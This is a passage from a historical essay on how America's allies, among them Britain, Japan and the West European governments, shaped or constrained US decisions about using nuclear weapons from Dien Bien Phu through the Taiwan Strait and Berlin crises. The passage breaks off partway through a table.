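Dulles had already met congressional leaders on 3 April, and Jackson writes that they refused to support military intervention unless Britain took part. The administration therefore tried to assemble a coalition, and Dulles travelled to London and Paris in mid-April. He came home believing that Britain had agreed to examine a collective defence of Southeast Asia with other interested governments.

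On Easter Sunday, 18 April, the British ambassador, Roger Makins, came to Dulles's house and said that Eden had instructed him not to attend the first meeting of the nine countries involved. To hide the disagreement, Dulles instead hastily invited the 16 nations that had fought on the American side in Korea. Eden later explained that he had overlooked a forthcoming conference of India, Pakistan, Burma, Ceylon and Indonesia in Colombo. Dulles did not believe that the refusal was only a delay.

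Admiral Arthur Radford, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs, joined the talks in Paris. After hearing him, Eden flew to London instead of going straight to Geneva, where an international conference on Korea and Indochina was about to open. He saw Churchill on Saturday 24 April and the Cabinet on Sunday. They decided that Britain would take no part in military action in Indochina, or plan for it, until the conference was over, and Eden took that decision to Geneva.

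Other allies were cautious too. In his memoirs, which the State Department quotes, Eisenhower mentions a report on 29 April that Australia and New Zealand had retreated from their original position. Dien Bien Phu fell on 7 May.

### Did Dulles offer France the bomb?

On 25 March the army's planning staff concluded that tactical nuclear weapons could relieve the garrison. Other branches of the military questioned the military value and political consequences of using them. General Ridgway, now army chief of staff, had the study shelved, and Eisenhower decided against nuclear strikes, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Viet Minh Attack Dien Bien Phu*.

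A contributor to The New York Review of Books writes that in early April Radford sent Dulles the conclusions of a second study, by a Pentagon group that favoured using three tactical atomic weapons. The VVA Veteran, a veterans' magazine, describes a plan to drop three bombs in a triangle around the valley, possibly from carriers in the South China Sea. These accounts are good evidence that officers prepared options and that Dulles knew of at least one, but weaker evidence that Eisenhower came close to approving any of them.

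The story that Dulles offered atomic bombs to France began with Bidault. In August 1954 American diplomats showed a French official, Roland de Margerie, a draft statement about the spring negotiations. Margerie said it left out Dulles's offer, made privately to Bidault during a break in talks at the French foreign ministry. An American diplomat asked whether Dulles had only been speculating about whether the bombs might be useful, and Margerie said no. Bidault had told him the story immediately after the conversation. Dillon (1954) warned Dulles in *The Ambassador in France (Dillon) to the Department of State* that Bidault might publish this version and take credit for having prevented the use of the bomb.

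Dulles replied that he was "totally mystified". He had no memory of an offer, the American notes did not mention one, and American law forbade it, as Bidault knew. He wondered whether Bidault had misunderstood his statement to NATO. Dillon reported on 10 August that Margerie now agreed there had been a misunderstanding and remembered that Bidault had been ill and "incoherent" on 23 April.

Margerie's change of mind is not strong evidence, because it came after an American diplomat had told him that Bidault was obviously mistaken, and both governments wanted to keep the matter quiet. The missing notes do not prove much either, because American officials had left Truman's promise to Attlee out of the official record in 1950 and the conversation with Bidault was supposedly private. Dulles's legal argument is more persuasive, because the Atomic Energy Act makes a firm offer of American bombs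 to France very unlikely, though it would not have stopped him from asking whether the bombs might help.

Bidault repeated his account in his memoirs, published in English in 1967. He wrote that Dulles had asked "if we would like the US to give us two atomic bombs". Jackson finds no hard evidence of an offer and says Dulles had no authority to make one. He also quotes Maurice Schumann, a French politician and later foreign minister, who said Dulles "didn't really offer" but made a suggestion and asked a question. Another historian, Fred Logevall, told Jackson that Dulles at least raised the possibility in very general terms.

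*Dien Bien Phu 'Offer of A-bombs by U.S.'*, in Papers Past, repeats a 1971 magazine report that Laniel accepted the bombs with reservations and Navarre advised against using them. This account contradicts Bidault's on who received the offer and how the recipient answered, and it deserves little weight.

Dulles most likely mentioned atomic bombs, and an exhausted Bidault took this as an offer. Margerie said Bidault declined because he thought the bombs would do no good tactically and would lose the West all support in Asia. In his memoirs, Bidault stressed the danger to French troops. So if Dulles did raise the idea, France turned it down even though the bombs were meant to save its own soldiers.

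### What Britain's refusal stopped

Jackson attributes the absence of any American intervention to Britain's refusal. The case for this is strong in late April. Congressional leaders had made British participation a condition, the garrison had days left, and Eden's answer made the condition impossible to meet in time. Because of that condition, Britain could influence the decision by staying out, without closing an airfield or threatening anything.

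The council's discussion on 6 May shows that other obstacles would have remained even if Britain had joined. Dulles's four conditions required France to give genuine independence to Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, give the Americans a larger part in training local troops, share the planning of operations, and stay in the fight. The French had not responded to his hints. Their cabinet was so divided that it avoided full meetings, and Dulles said there was an overwhelming sentiment in France to get out of Indochina.

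Dulles told the council that if France had a government able to agree, and the Australian government was re-elected later that month, the United States "might well consider armed intervention in Indochina without the British". He thought this was risky because open Chinese intervention was much more likely if Britain stayed out. But he treated French agreement as indispensable and British participation as something he might do without, at least at first.

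Eisenhower, who joined the meeting partway through, said that talk of intervening alone was completely inconsistent with American foreign policy, and that the United States could not enter the war without Congress's agreement. He also disliked a coalition of "the five white nations", meaning the United States, Britain, France, Australia and New Zealand, and wanted to include Asian states. Eden offered staff talks among those five, but still no military commitment before the Geneva conference ended. Eisenhower called the offer a significant advance and wanted to pursue it. The council accepted the talks on the understanding that they would not replace a wider regional group. These exchanges are in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 195th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954).

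In June the intelligence agencies considered an intervention by American air and naval forces alongside the French and small Thai and Philippine contingents. The army's intelligence chief objected that such an "unbalanced and insufficient" force could not destroy the Viet Minh. Congress, French politics and military doubts might have prevented intervention later even if Eden had agreed.

The claim that Britain stopped the use of atomic weapons is much weaker. Dulles described two French requests to the council, both for air strikes, and did not mention atomic bombs in either. The army had shelved its own study in the spring, and Bidault saw no use for the bombs. Britain's refusal to join a war removed the most likely setting for an American atomic strike, but there is no sign that Eisenhower had decided to order one and changed his mind because of British objections.

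The British refusal did not end American interest in the option. The agencies' forecast of 15 June still assumed that the United States would use nuclear weapons in Indochina if it found them militarily advantageous. The agencies thought such use would hasten China's decision on whether to enter the war. Whether it drew China in or frightened it off would depend partly on how it affected the unity of the Atlantic alliance and of any new regional grouping, according to the State Department's *Communist Reactions to Certain US Courses of Action With Respect to Indochina* (1954). By this reasoning, an open quarrel with allies could make nuclear weapons less effective in keeping China out of the war.

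On 23 June 1954, Dulles told the National Security Council that abolishing atomic weapons would ease American problems with allies (National Security Council 1954). Sixteen months earlier, he had wanted to persuade those allies that atomic weapons were no different from any others.

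## The Taiwan Strait crises and the objections of Asian allies, 1954 to 1960

Quemoy and Matsu are two groups of small islands within a few miles of the Chinese mainland. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government kept garrisons there after it lost the Chinese civil war in 1949 and retreated to Taiwan, which Americans then usually called Formosa. Communist forces began heavily shelling Quemoy in September 1954 and again in August 1958. In both crises American leaders considered using atomic weapons to hold the islands.

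Most allied governments sympathised with the American commitment to Taiwan, but they thought the offshore islands of Quemoy and Matsu rightfully belonged to China and did not matter to Taiwan's defence. Apart from the Nationalists, no ally had troops at risk, so allied governments could withhold little except their bases and political support.

### The first crisis

The National Security Council discussed the islands on 12 September 1954. Most of the Joint Chiefs wanted to help defend them, but Ridgway, the army chief of staff, did not. According to State Department records of the meeting, Dulles argued that losing the islands would hurt the Nationalists, but that fighting for them would mean war with China, which he expected almost everyone except Rhee and Chiang to condemn. He added that the British feared atomic war. He proposed taking the dispute to the UN Security Council, and New Zealand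 agreed to sponsor a ceasefire resolution.

Five days later Dulles told Eden that defending the islands would require nuclear weapons, according to Hyun's *Behind the Storm*, a history of American defence policy in East Asia. In January 1955 Eisenhower approved a new statement of security policy, which said the United States had to be prepared to lose allied support if the alternative was giving way to Communist aggression. As written, the policy let allied objections weigh against a nuclear strike but not rule it out.

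Communist troops captured a small Nationalist island in January 1955, and Chiang agreed to evacuate the nearby Tachen islands. Congress then authorised Eisenhower to use force to protect Taiwan and "related" territories, by 409 votes to 3 in the House and 85 to 3 in the Senate. The resolution did not name Quemoy and Matsu, so Eisenhower could decide for himself whether to fight for them, and he avoided saying whether he would.

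### The threats of March 1955

Dulles came back from a visit to Taipei in early March convinced that the danger was greater than he had thought. According to Alexander's *Atomic War Over Quemoy?*, Dulles told Eisenhower that the United States could not let the Communists crush the garrisons and that defending them would require atomic weapons, and Eisenhower agreed.

On 10 March Dulles told the council that there was at least an even chance the United States would have to fight in the area. He called for urgent steps to prepare American and foreign opinion for the use of tactical atomic weapons, which the United States might need "within the next month or two". He said that if hostile opinion prevented their use, the United States would have to revise its whole military programme and pay for conventional forces as well. He warned that opinion in Asia was not at all ready.

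According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 240th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Radford supported him, saying that the United States had too few air bases in the region to attack China effectively with conventional weapons. One aircraft with an atomic bomb could do as much damage as many with ordinary bombs, so an atomic attack needed fewer airfields. A host government that closed its bases would therefore have hampered a conventional war more than a nuclear one, and might have made Washington readier to use the bomb.

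The US Air Force's *Capabilities of Entire USAF Considering Atomic vs H.E. Weapons*, a memorandum of 31 March 1955, compared atomic with high-explosive attacks in defence of the islands. Part of the difficulty was that an unmodified B-47 jet bomber could carry only four conventional bombs of 500 or 1,000 pounds. Converting one to carry 21 took about 1,100 hours of labour.

The administration began its campaign to prepare opinion within days. On 15 March Dulles spoke publicly of using small nuclear weapons against military targets, which he said could win on the battlefield without harming civilians. When a reporter asked Eisenhower about this the next day, he said he saw no reason why such weapons shouldn't be used against strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Vice President Richard Nixon soon told an audience in Chicago that tactical atomic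 explosives were now conventional. Dulles had privately asked NATO to accept the same idea the previous April.

The allies had not agreed to these public threats, and Eisenhower was more cautious in private. On 11 March, Hyun writes, he told his advisers that he would use atomic weapons only as a last resort and only after advising the allies. He also wanted to stay out of any fighting for the next few weeks, because direct involvement "might critically damage us in Europe".

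Eisenhower was worried about the Paris agreements, which would bring West Germany into NATO but still needed ratification by some European parliaments. Dulles had told the council that the United States should play for time until the parliaments finished ratifying them. This is some of the best evidence of allied influence in the first crisis, although no European government had to threaten anything. Until they ratified the agreements that spring, European parliaments could still reject a plan that Washington badly wanted.

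On 16 March, American intelligence agencies also warned, in the CIA's *Communist Capabilities and Intentions with Respect to the Offshore Islands and Taiwan* (1955), that fighting for the islands before ratification might jeopardise the agreements. But they expected existing alliances to survive even if the United States bombed military targets throughout eastern China.

The agencies thought the main reaction to American use of nuclear weapons would be shock, especially if the United States used them to defend the offshore islands. Some European and Asian allies might condone their use to stop an actual invasion of Taiwan, if convinced that the weapons were necessary and that the Americans were trying to spare civilians. South Korea and the Nationalists would almost certainly approve in any case. Japan would probably move towards neutrality if it thought general war was imminent.

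### What Britain, Canada and Australia wanted

Britain and Canada wanted Chiang to leave the coastal islands. On 24 March Lester Pearson, the Canadian foreign minister, told his parliament that it was possible to distinguish between Taiwan and these islands. Four days later Eden told Dulles that Britain shared this view. Eden wanted Chiang's forces off the islands before the Communists attacked.

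Eden had also refused to go ahead with New Zealand's ceasefire resolution. He thought a debate would only expose the differences between the United States and its friends, and would look like an attempt to guarantee Chiang's hold on the islands. Dulles replied that he had expected the Soviet Union to veto the resolution but had not expected Eden to, but he agreed to hold it back in deference to British views. Eden insisted that Britain was not trying to exercise a veto. On the resolution, though, its objection had nearly that effect, because Dulles could not easily present the United States as the leader of a united group at the United Nations if Britain publicly disagreed.

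Australia's position was less clear, but it apparently feared a wider war more than it opposed American policy. The agencies saw both approval and concern in Canberra, with approval apparently stronger. They expected Australia to support an American decision to defend the islands while fearing that the fighting would spread. Eisenhower told Churchill that the Australians and New Zealanders seemed as worried as the Americans about Communist expansion in Asia. Hyun writes that the Commonwealth as a whole pressed for the Nationalists to withdraw from the islands voluntarily.

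On 28 March, Dulles and his senior advisers argued over how much these objections should matter. Robert Bowie, the head of policy planning, proposed evacuating the islands peacefully to unite the allies behind the defence of Taiwan. He thought Canada, Australia, New Zealand and perhaps even Britain might then guarantee Taiwan.

Other officials were considering a general attack on China in reply to an assault on the islands. Douglas MacArthur II, a senior State Department official and the general's nephew, warned that the allies would see this as an attempt to destroy the Chinese government. He said they would expect the Soviet Union to enter the war and would back away from the United States all over the world. Under Secretary of State Herbert Hoover Jr. answered that the allies had been backing away from American policy in Asia anyway.

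Dulles partly agreed with Hoover. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, March 28, 1955* (1955) also records his worry that the United States could not "splurge" its limited supply of atomic weapons without endangering the balance of power. He wondered whether even Chiang might think an atomic attack on the mainland was a poor way to win the Chinese people's support.

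By then Eisenhower was looking for a way out. He wrote in his diary on 26 March that war did not seem as close as some of his colleagues believed. *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Hoover) to the Secretary* (1955) describes a White House meeting on 1 April about sending some 10,000 Americans to Taiwan to operate anti-aircraft equipment and train the Nationalists to use it. This would have strengthened the island the allies were willing to see defended. On 20 April Eisenhower sent Radford and an assistant secretary of state, Walter Robertson, to persuade Chiang to leave Quemoy and Matsu voluntarily, but Chiang refused.

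Three days later Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, offered to negotiate with the United States, and the crisis eased. Allied objections were only one reason for Eisenhower's caution. Hyun notes that the nuclear talk had also alarmed the American public, and that Eisenhower did not think the islands were worth an all-out war. But in April he tried to get what Britain and Canada had been asking for, and was stopped by Chiang, the ally who depended on him most.

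### The estimate of July 1958

American planners kept preparing for early nuclear use. In May 1958 a study by the State and Defense Departments and the Joint Chiefs examined how the United States would fight limited wars in Asia. In four hypothetical cases, the study assumed that the United States would use nuclear weapons selectively from the start. The National Security Council asked the intelligence agencies how the Communists and the rest of the world would react. Their answer, SNIE 100-7-58, is dated 22 July, a month before the second crisis began. The State Department's *Sino-Soviet and Free World Reactions to US Use of Nuclear Weapons* gives the full text.

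| Communist attack | Nuclear targets assumed | Likely Communist response | Likely allied response |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea invades South Korea | Military targets in Korea and China | Probably nuclear, with Soviet-supplied weapons | Early sympathy, then pressure from the main NATO allies to stop nuclear attacks |
| China attacks Quemoy and Matsu | The invasion force, and military targets up to 500 nautical miles away | Probably nuclear attacks on Taiwan and the American fleet; probably retreat if the strikes stayed local | Highly adverse, with most allies avoiding any connection |
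| China invades Taiwan | The invasion force and its bases, then other targets in China if necessary | Nuclear attacks on American bases if strikes went deep into China; less certain if they stayed local | Some support, but strong pressure for a ceasefire |
| North Vietnam invades South Vietnam and Laos | The invaders, North Vietnam and nearby parts of China | An even chance of fighting on without nuclear weapons if the strikes stayed in Indochina | Less adverse if the strikes were few and stayed in Indochina |

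The agencies expected condemnation to outweigh approval in most countries. A quick victory without heavy civilian casualties would soften the reaction but not remove the stigma of having used nuclear weapons first. The reaction would be strongest in Asia, where many people would see the strikes as "callous white indifference to the lives of Asians". The agencies thought large civilian casualties might permanently weaken the anti-Communist position there.

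Japan was the most serious practical problem. The agencies judged that it would probably not allow the United States to use its bases there, and almost certainly would not in a war over Taiwan. In a Korean war, Japan would sympathise with South Korea, but it would almost certainly demand that the United States launch no nuclear attacks from its territory, and might insist that American forces leave altogether. If a war over Quemoy dragged on and killed many Chinese civilians, the United States might have to give up its bases in Japan, and Japan would press it harder to leave Okinawa too.

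The planners had already allowed for Japanese opposition. Their scenarios for Quemoy and Taiwan began with Japan announcing that it would never permit atomic warfare from its territory, and in the Taiwan scenario the United States used all its bases in the region except those in Japan. So they thought a nuclear campaign would still be possible without the Japanese bases.

The agencies predicted that the NATO allies might tolerate the use of nuclear weapons for a time if North Korea had plainly attacked first, but that most would not think Taiwan important enough to justify a serious risk of general war. They also expected that, in the longer term, public pressure would grow in allied countries to restrict American nuclear strikes from bases elsewhere in the world. Using the bomb over Taiwan could therefore weaken the American position in Europe, where the bases mattered more.

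The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence objected to the forecast's weighing of opinion. He accepted that there would initially be considerable adverse reaction, especially in Asia, but thought nobody could know whether "the boos would drown out the applause". He also argued that small, accurate weapons need not kill many civilians. His first point is fair, since the forecast concerned hypothetical wars. Still, the forecast came mainly from an intelligence system that included the armed services and had no obvious reason to exaggerate allied objections.

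The forecast of enemy behaviour had changed more. In 1955 the agencies thought the Communists would probably not answer American nuclear weapons in kind. By 1958 they saw a "grave risk" that they would, with American bases in Asia among the likely targets. Allied governments and American forces both had more to fear, so from this point it is harder to tell whether Washington held back because of its allies or because of Soviet weapons.

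### The second crisis

On 14 August 1958 Eisenhower told the National Security Council that the islands had no strategic value and warned against hasty action that might widen a conflict. Nine days later the Communists began shelling Quemoy again.

The military plan called for early nuclear strikes. Air force planners expected to begin with bombs of 10 to 15 kilotons, roughly the size of the Hiroshima bomb, on airfields near Amoy, the port facing Quemoy. The Joint Chiefs asked Eisenhower for permission to use nuclear weapons as soon as fighting began. He refused and said that nobody could use them without his approval, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday This Would Be the Signal for General Nuclear War* (2010), which draws on an air force history. Commanders were to prepare to fight with conventional weapons first and keep nuclear strikes in reserve.

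Gerard Smith, Bowie's successor as head of policy planning, had warned that month that the military plans carried a "very grave risk of general nuclear war". Without a local non-nuclear defence, he wrote, the United States had no "politically feasible" way to defend the islands. Eisenhower agreed, according to Unredacted. Smith's reasoning matched the July estimate, which had forecast nuclear attacks on Taiwan and the fleet. Allied hostility probably helped make the plans politically unfeasible, but the danger of Soviet retaliation was the more urgent reason to change them.

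Early in September Dulles met the Joint Chiefs, who described a first use of atomic weapons followed by a pause, in the hope that the enemy would stop. Dulles asked whether this made sense. He said that if allied hostility would keep the United States from using nuclear weapons outside NATO's area, except in reply to a Soviet attack, perhaps it was wrong to rely on them so heavily. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, answered that the United States was partly in a war of nerves and that Communists had inspired the opposition in Japan.

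Dulles had raised this question in March 1955, when his remedy was to change public opinion. Three and a half years later he was asking whether the strategy itself was mistaken.

Dulles also wrote to Harold Macmillan, by then the British prime minister, that American intervention might not succeed without at least some small atomic weapons, which Dulles hoped would explode in the air and leave no fallout. Macmillan was anxious about the islands and knew that a war over them would be very unpopular in Britain. He pressed for a diplomatic settlement but did not threaten to oppose the United States in public, because he was determined to avoid another split like the one over Suez in 1956. Dulles kept Macmillan informed but did not offer him a share in the decision.

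When Dulles visited Taipei in late October, he asked Chiang whether he wanted the United States to use nuclear weapons. Chiang said at first that tactical weapons might be advisable. Dulles explained that weapons powerful enough to destroy the dug-in guns would kill enormous numbers of people, and Chiang replied that he did not want them used if they would bring on a world war. Chiang also hoped to return to the mainland as its ruler, so he had his own reason not to want it bombed.

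By then the immediate danger had passed. American warships had escorted Nationalist supply convoys most of the way to Quemoy, the garrison had held out, and China had announced a ceasefire on 6 October. Eisenhower therefore did not have to decide what to do if conventional weapons failed. His order to use only conventional weapons at first was a real restraint, but the July estimate, the doubtful value of the islands and the success of the convoys made it easier to maintain.

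### Bases that needed nobody's consent

Washington had begun reducing its need for allied permission before either crisis. In June 1953, Eisenhower approved sending complete atomic weapons overseas, but only to places under sole American control, such as Guam and ships at sea.

The United States had governed Okinawa since 1945, and the peace treaty with Japan left it with full administrative powers over the island, so it could store weapons and launch attacks from there without asking Tokyo. In December 1954, during the first Taiwan crisis, the Eisenhower administration deployed nuclear weapons to Okinawa and nuclear-capable aircraft carriers to the Taiwan Strait. In 1958 five B-47s stood on alert on Guam, ready to attack airfields on the Chinese mainland.

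Some allies also welcomed the weapons. Rhee's government in South Korea wanted American forces and feared losing them. In 1957 the United States closed its Far East Command in Tokyo, moved the United Nations Command to Seoul and decided to send tactical nuclear weapons to South Korea, where they arrived early in 1958. Hyun explains the shift partly by Japan's reluctance and partly by Washington's fear that an attack on China from Japanese bases might lead to war with the Soviet Union. Japan's objections had therefore helped to move the weapons closer to China and North Korea.

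These arrangements weakened host governments' leverage over the opening nuclear strikes. They were less useful for a long war, for which the United States still wanted Japan's ports, repair yards and airfields.

### How Japan kept warheads out

The security treaty of 1951 gave Japan no say over how American forces used their bases there. Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida had promised to support United Nations operations in the Far East, chiefly the war in Korea. The Soviet Union and China had agreed in 1950 to help each other against Japan or any state allied with it, which increased the danger to Japan.

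Japanese opinion was already strongly against nuclear weapons when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 contaminated the crew of a fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. That December Ichiro Hatoyama became prime minister and tried to reduce the risk of Japan being drawn into an American war. Dulles refused to renegotiate the security treaty, but Hatoyama's government had more success on nuclear weapons.

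On 25 March 1955, days after Eisenhower's remark about bullets, General John Hull told the Japanese foreign minister, Mamoru Shigemitsu, that American forces in Japan would receive Honest John rockets, which could carry conventional or nuclear warheads. Hull said no atomic warheads would come "except in a war emergency". The Japanese objected even to the rockets, and the two governments agreed to keep the warheads out unless the international situation grew worse. In July Hatoyama and Shigemitsu told parliament that Washington had promised to consult Japan before deploying nuclear weapons.

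The Americans stored bombs without their nuclear cores at two airbases in Japan, as they had in Britain in 1950, and navy ships carrying nuclear weapons used the harbours of Sasebo and Yokosuka. But Japan had kept complete weapons off its soil, and Hyun counts the public outcry among the reasons Washington decided to keep its bases there conventional. This was one of the clearer successes of an American ally in these years, and it came from Japan's control over its territory.

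American officials did not expect the opposition to fade soon. In 1959 the intelligence agencies wrote that the Japanese had developed "what amounts to a national phobia" about using or testing nuclear weapons. They added that other countries put strong pressure on any nation that acted alone in a local crisis that might involve its friends. The State Department's *Implications for the Free World and the Communist Bloc* also records their view that the public saw little difference between large and small nuclear weapons, which was at odds with Dulles's idea that people would accept the small ones.

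### The arrangement of 1960

Japan and the United States signed a new security treaty on 19 January 1960. In notes exchanged that day, the United States formally agreed to consult Japan before making major changes in the deployment of its forces into Japan or in their equipment, and before using Japanese bases for combat operations other than the defence of Japan. Major changes in equipment were understood to mean nuclear weapons.

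By itself, this was only a duty to consult. But Eisenhower also assured Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi, in their joint communiqué, that the United States did not intend to act against the Japanese government's wishes on these matters. That brought the promise close to a right of consent over the bases and made it firmer than the assurance Britain had obtained in 1952.

Secret understandings weakened the promise. On 6 January MacArthur, now the American ambassador in Tokyo, and Aiichiro Fujiyama, the Japanese foreign minister, had initialled a confidential record of what the notes meant. It left existing procedures for visits by American warships and aircraft unchanged. The Americans took this to mean that ships carrying nuclear weapons could still call at Japanese ports without consultation. The record also allowed the United States to move its forces out of Japan without consultation, so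 aircraft could fly to Okinawa and go to war from there.

A second secret document allowed American forces to launch immediate combat operations from Japan, without prior consultation, if the Communists again attacked the United Nations forces in Korea. Washington had wanted to be sure it could use its Japanese bases in this kind of emergency, in which, according to the 1958 estimate, Japan was expected to object. The document did not state that the operations could be nuclear, but by waiving consultation it removed Tokyo's chance to ask beforehand whether they would be.

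The Japanese public knew none of this, and many people thought even the published treaty tied them too closely to American wars. Huge protests in May and June 1960 forced Kishi to cancel a visit by Eisenhower, and Kishi resigned soon after the treaty took effect. For decades, his successors told parliament that no nuclear weapons could have entered Japanese ports, because the United States had not asked for consultation.

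In 2010 a panel of scholars appointed by the Japanese foreign ministry confirmed the Korean agreement. On the port visits it found a looser arrangement, in which the two governments had understood the 1960 record differently and avoided settling the difference. Both had reason to avoid it, since the American navy kept its access and Japanese ministers could keep saying that their country had a veto.

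## Berlin, NATO and the fear for European cities, 1955 to 1973

Unlike Japan, which kept complete nuclear weapons off its soil, most of America's European allies accepted them because they relied on the American nuclear threat to deter a Soviet invasion. By 1955 they had estimates of how many of their own people would die if deterrence failed.

### The expected dead

In the winter of 1954–55 William Strath, head of the British government's war-planning secretariat, led a group of officials who studied a Soviet attack with hydrogen bombs. They assumed that ten bombs, each with the force of ten million tons of TNT, would fall mainly on large cities. They expected an attack without warning to kill 12 million people and seriously injure four million more, together nearly a third of the population. In 1951, when Churchill warned the Commons about Britain's exposure, he had imagined an attack with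 50 atomic bombs.

*A Threat of the Utmost Gravity to our Survival as a Nation* (Hall, 2026) describes the group's warning that radioactive dust from a single bomb would drift down over one to two hundred miles. The officials thought that virtually no part of Britain would be free from the risk, and that the government could not afford adequate shelters for everyone. They doubted that the country could continue a war after such an attack. On 25 March 1955 Norman Brook, the cabinet secretary, reported that the heads of the departments concerned endorsed these conclusions in substance (National Archives, *Fall-out from a hydrogen bomb*, 1955). Harold Macmillan, then defence minister, was prime minister when the Berlin crisis began.

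In late June 1955, weeks after West Germany joined NATO, the alliance's air forces held an exercise called Carte Blanche over West Germany, the Low Countries and part of France. They rehearsed a war with tactical nuclear weapons but carried no real ones. Airmen from eleven nations flew 12,347 sorties, according to *Air Defender 23 and its predecessors*, an account by the German armed forces. That summer West Germans learned the casualty figures for the imaginary war, most often quoted as 1.7 million Germans dead and 3.5 million wounded.

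Accounts of NATO's 1955 war game differ on the number of simulated bombs. Trench Art's *A 1955 War Game Was NATO's First Glimpse Into the Nuclear Abyss* says that 268 of 335 fell on West Germany. *Kampf dem Atomtod*, a German account, repeats a figure of 171 from the magazine *Der Spiegel*. Blackwell (2020), in *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance*, gives only 33 bombs and a combined total of about a million dead and wounded, well out of line with the others. On any of these figures, West Germany would have suffered terribly in its own defence, since NATO would have used many of its weapons against invaders on German soil.

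The accounts also disagree about the public reaction. Trench Art describes horror among citizens, especially in West Germany, while *Kampf dem Atomtod* finds surprisingly little response despite the press coverage. The reaction may have been delayed. West German Chancellor Adenauer won an absolute majority in 1957, and mass protests came only in 1958, when parliament voted to let the new army have weapons that could deliver American warheads.

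### What European governments wanted

Because they feared destruction, European governments wanted the American threat to be believable enough that no war would begin, but they also wanted a say before anyone fired a nuclear weapon. Betts (2025), in *Nervous Allies and Trump*, adds that governments tended to worry more about abandonment and tried to make NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons first more credible, while their publics tended to worry more about entrapment and were markedly anti-nuclear.

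In a 1959 forecast that the State Department later published, American intelligence agencies thought most NATO governments could persuade their publics that an alliance based on nuclear deterrence was the best guarantee of security. West Germany had agreed in principle to equip its army with tactical nuclear weapons, despite Soviet threats of total devastation. But most governments that discussed taking American missiles kept publicity to a minimum and felt they had to explore negotiations with Moscow.

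It was hard to give the allies a say over nuclear use and also keep the threat of it credible. If every ally could veto a strike, Moscow might doubt that one would ever come, but an immediate American strike might leave no time to consult anyone.

For a few years the United States dealt with the credibility problem by giving allies weapons to fire. It assigned hundreds of its bombs to allied air forces for use in wartime, and its custody of them was often nominal. In 1960 members of Congress visiting a NATO airfield found German pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons, guarded only by one American enlisted man for every one or two planes. Betts distinguishes positive control, the assurance of being able to fire a weapon, from negative control, the ability to stop one from being fired. Allies had gained a little positive control, but they had no negative control over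 the American bomber force or the navy's missile submarines. The Kennedy administration then tightened American custody and introduced coded locks that only Americans could open.

In September 1958, during the second Taiwan Strait crisis, Charles de Gaulle, who had returned to power in France that year, proposed that France, Britain and the United States decide jointly on world strategy, including the use of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower did not agree. De Gaulle then refused to let the Americans keep nuclear weapons in France unless France controlled them, and in 1959 NATO moved about 200 American aircraft to bases in Britain and West Germany. His refusal complicated American planning, but other allies could host the aircraft.

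### Three views of Berlin

West Berlin lay more than 100 miles inside East Germany, and its garrison of about 11,000 American, British and French troops could not have held it against a serious attack. On 27 November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave, or he would hand control of the access routes to East Germany, which the Western governments did not recognise. If East Germany closed the roads, the allies would have to give way or use force, and any fighting might turn into a nuclear war.

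Macmillan wanted to negotiate because he did not think Britain should risk destruction over whether Soviet or East German officials checked travel papers. He visited Moscow from 21 February to 3 March 1959, then went to Paris, Bonn, Ottawa and Washington to report on his talks. According to the State Department, he and Eisenhower spent several days at Camp David discussing a summit meeting and their reply to a Soviet note. Western and Soviet foreign ministers met in Geneva that May, and Khrushchev let his deadline pass.

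Macmillan deserves some of the credit for these talks, although Eisenhower did not want to fight over Berlin either. A summit followed in Paris in May 1960 but collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

Adenauer distrusted Macmillan's diplomacy because he feared that the allies would accept the division of Germany to keep the peace in Berlin. He wanted the Americans to sound ready for nuclear war, but he dreaded one over Berlin, in which his country would have been the battlefield. When the crisis returned in 1961, his government favoured economic and naval pressure on the Soviet bloc before any fighting on land.

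De Gaulle opposed negotiating under threat. He believed Khrushchev would back down before any shooting started if the West stood firm, so he saw less danger than Macmillan in taking a hard line. But he did not trust the American guarantee in the longer term, and in 1961 he told Kennedy that he doubted the United States would sacrifice New York for Paris.

### Planning for selective nuclear strikes

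Khrushchev renewed his demands when he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961 and set a new deadline at the end of the year. That month the Joint Chiefs estimated the effects of the main American war plan for a paper on Berlin. A strike by the full force would kill an estimated 108 million of the 217 million Soviet citizens, 104 million people in China and 2.3 million in Poland, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). A threat to kill so many people was hard to believe in a dispute over access roads to Berlin.

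Officials therefore looked for smaller options. In September Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, proposed planning a limited first strike on the few Soviet missiles that could reach the United States. According to the National Security Archive, he aimed to reduce Soviet deaths and the danger to American territory. Such a strike alone would have left in place the many Soviet weapons that could reach only Europe, so Europeans had less to gain from it than Americans did.

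In a letter of 20 October (copy in CIA 1961), Kennedy set out four successive courses of action for General Lauris Norstad, who commanded both NATO's forces and American forces in Europe. The first three were small probes along the access routes, economic and naval pressure, and a larger conventional attack. The fourth began with "selective nuclear attacks", followed by limited tactical use and then general war. Kennedy told Norstad to use the sequence as guidance in his talks with allies, so Washington was at least willing to discuss nuclear options with them in advance.

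Allied governments then helped to plan for a Berlin crisis, and on 26 October NATO (1961) instructed its major commanders to prepare. NATO (1962) described plans for a nuclear explosion that would be visible from the ground but do as little damage as possible, or an air burst over a military target, such as an airfield or troop concentration, away from population centres. To reduce the risk of escalation, only Norstad, an American general, could direct the weapons' use within the allied command in Europe. He could not have fired them without the president's authority.

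### The estimate of October 1961

In a Special National Intelligence Estimate completed on 19 October 1961, American intelligence agencies studied how others would react to selective nuclear use. They assumed a scenario in which East Germany had blocked access to West Berlin, and American and Soviet forces were already fighting on a small scale without nuclear weapons. The table gives the five cases in the CIA's *Probable Soviet and Other Reactions to Certain US Military Measures* (1961).

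| American nuclear action | Expected Soviet reaction |
|---|---|
| A test in the atmosphere, as a demonstration | At most a similar demonstration; Moscow might think Washington was bluffing |
| One isolated military target outside the Soviet Union | Some military reply, perhaps nuclear |
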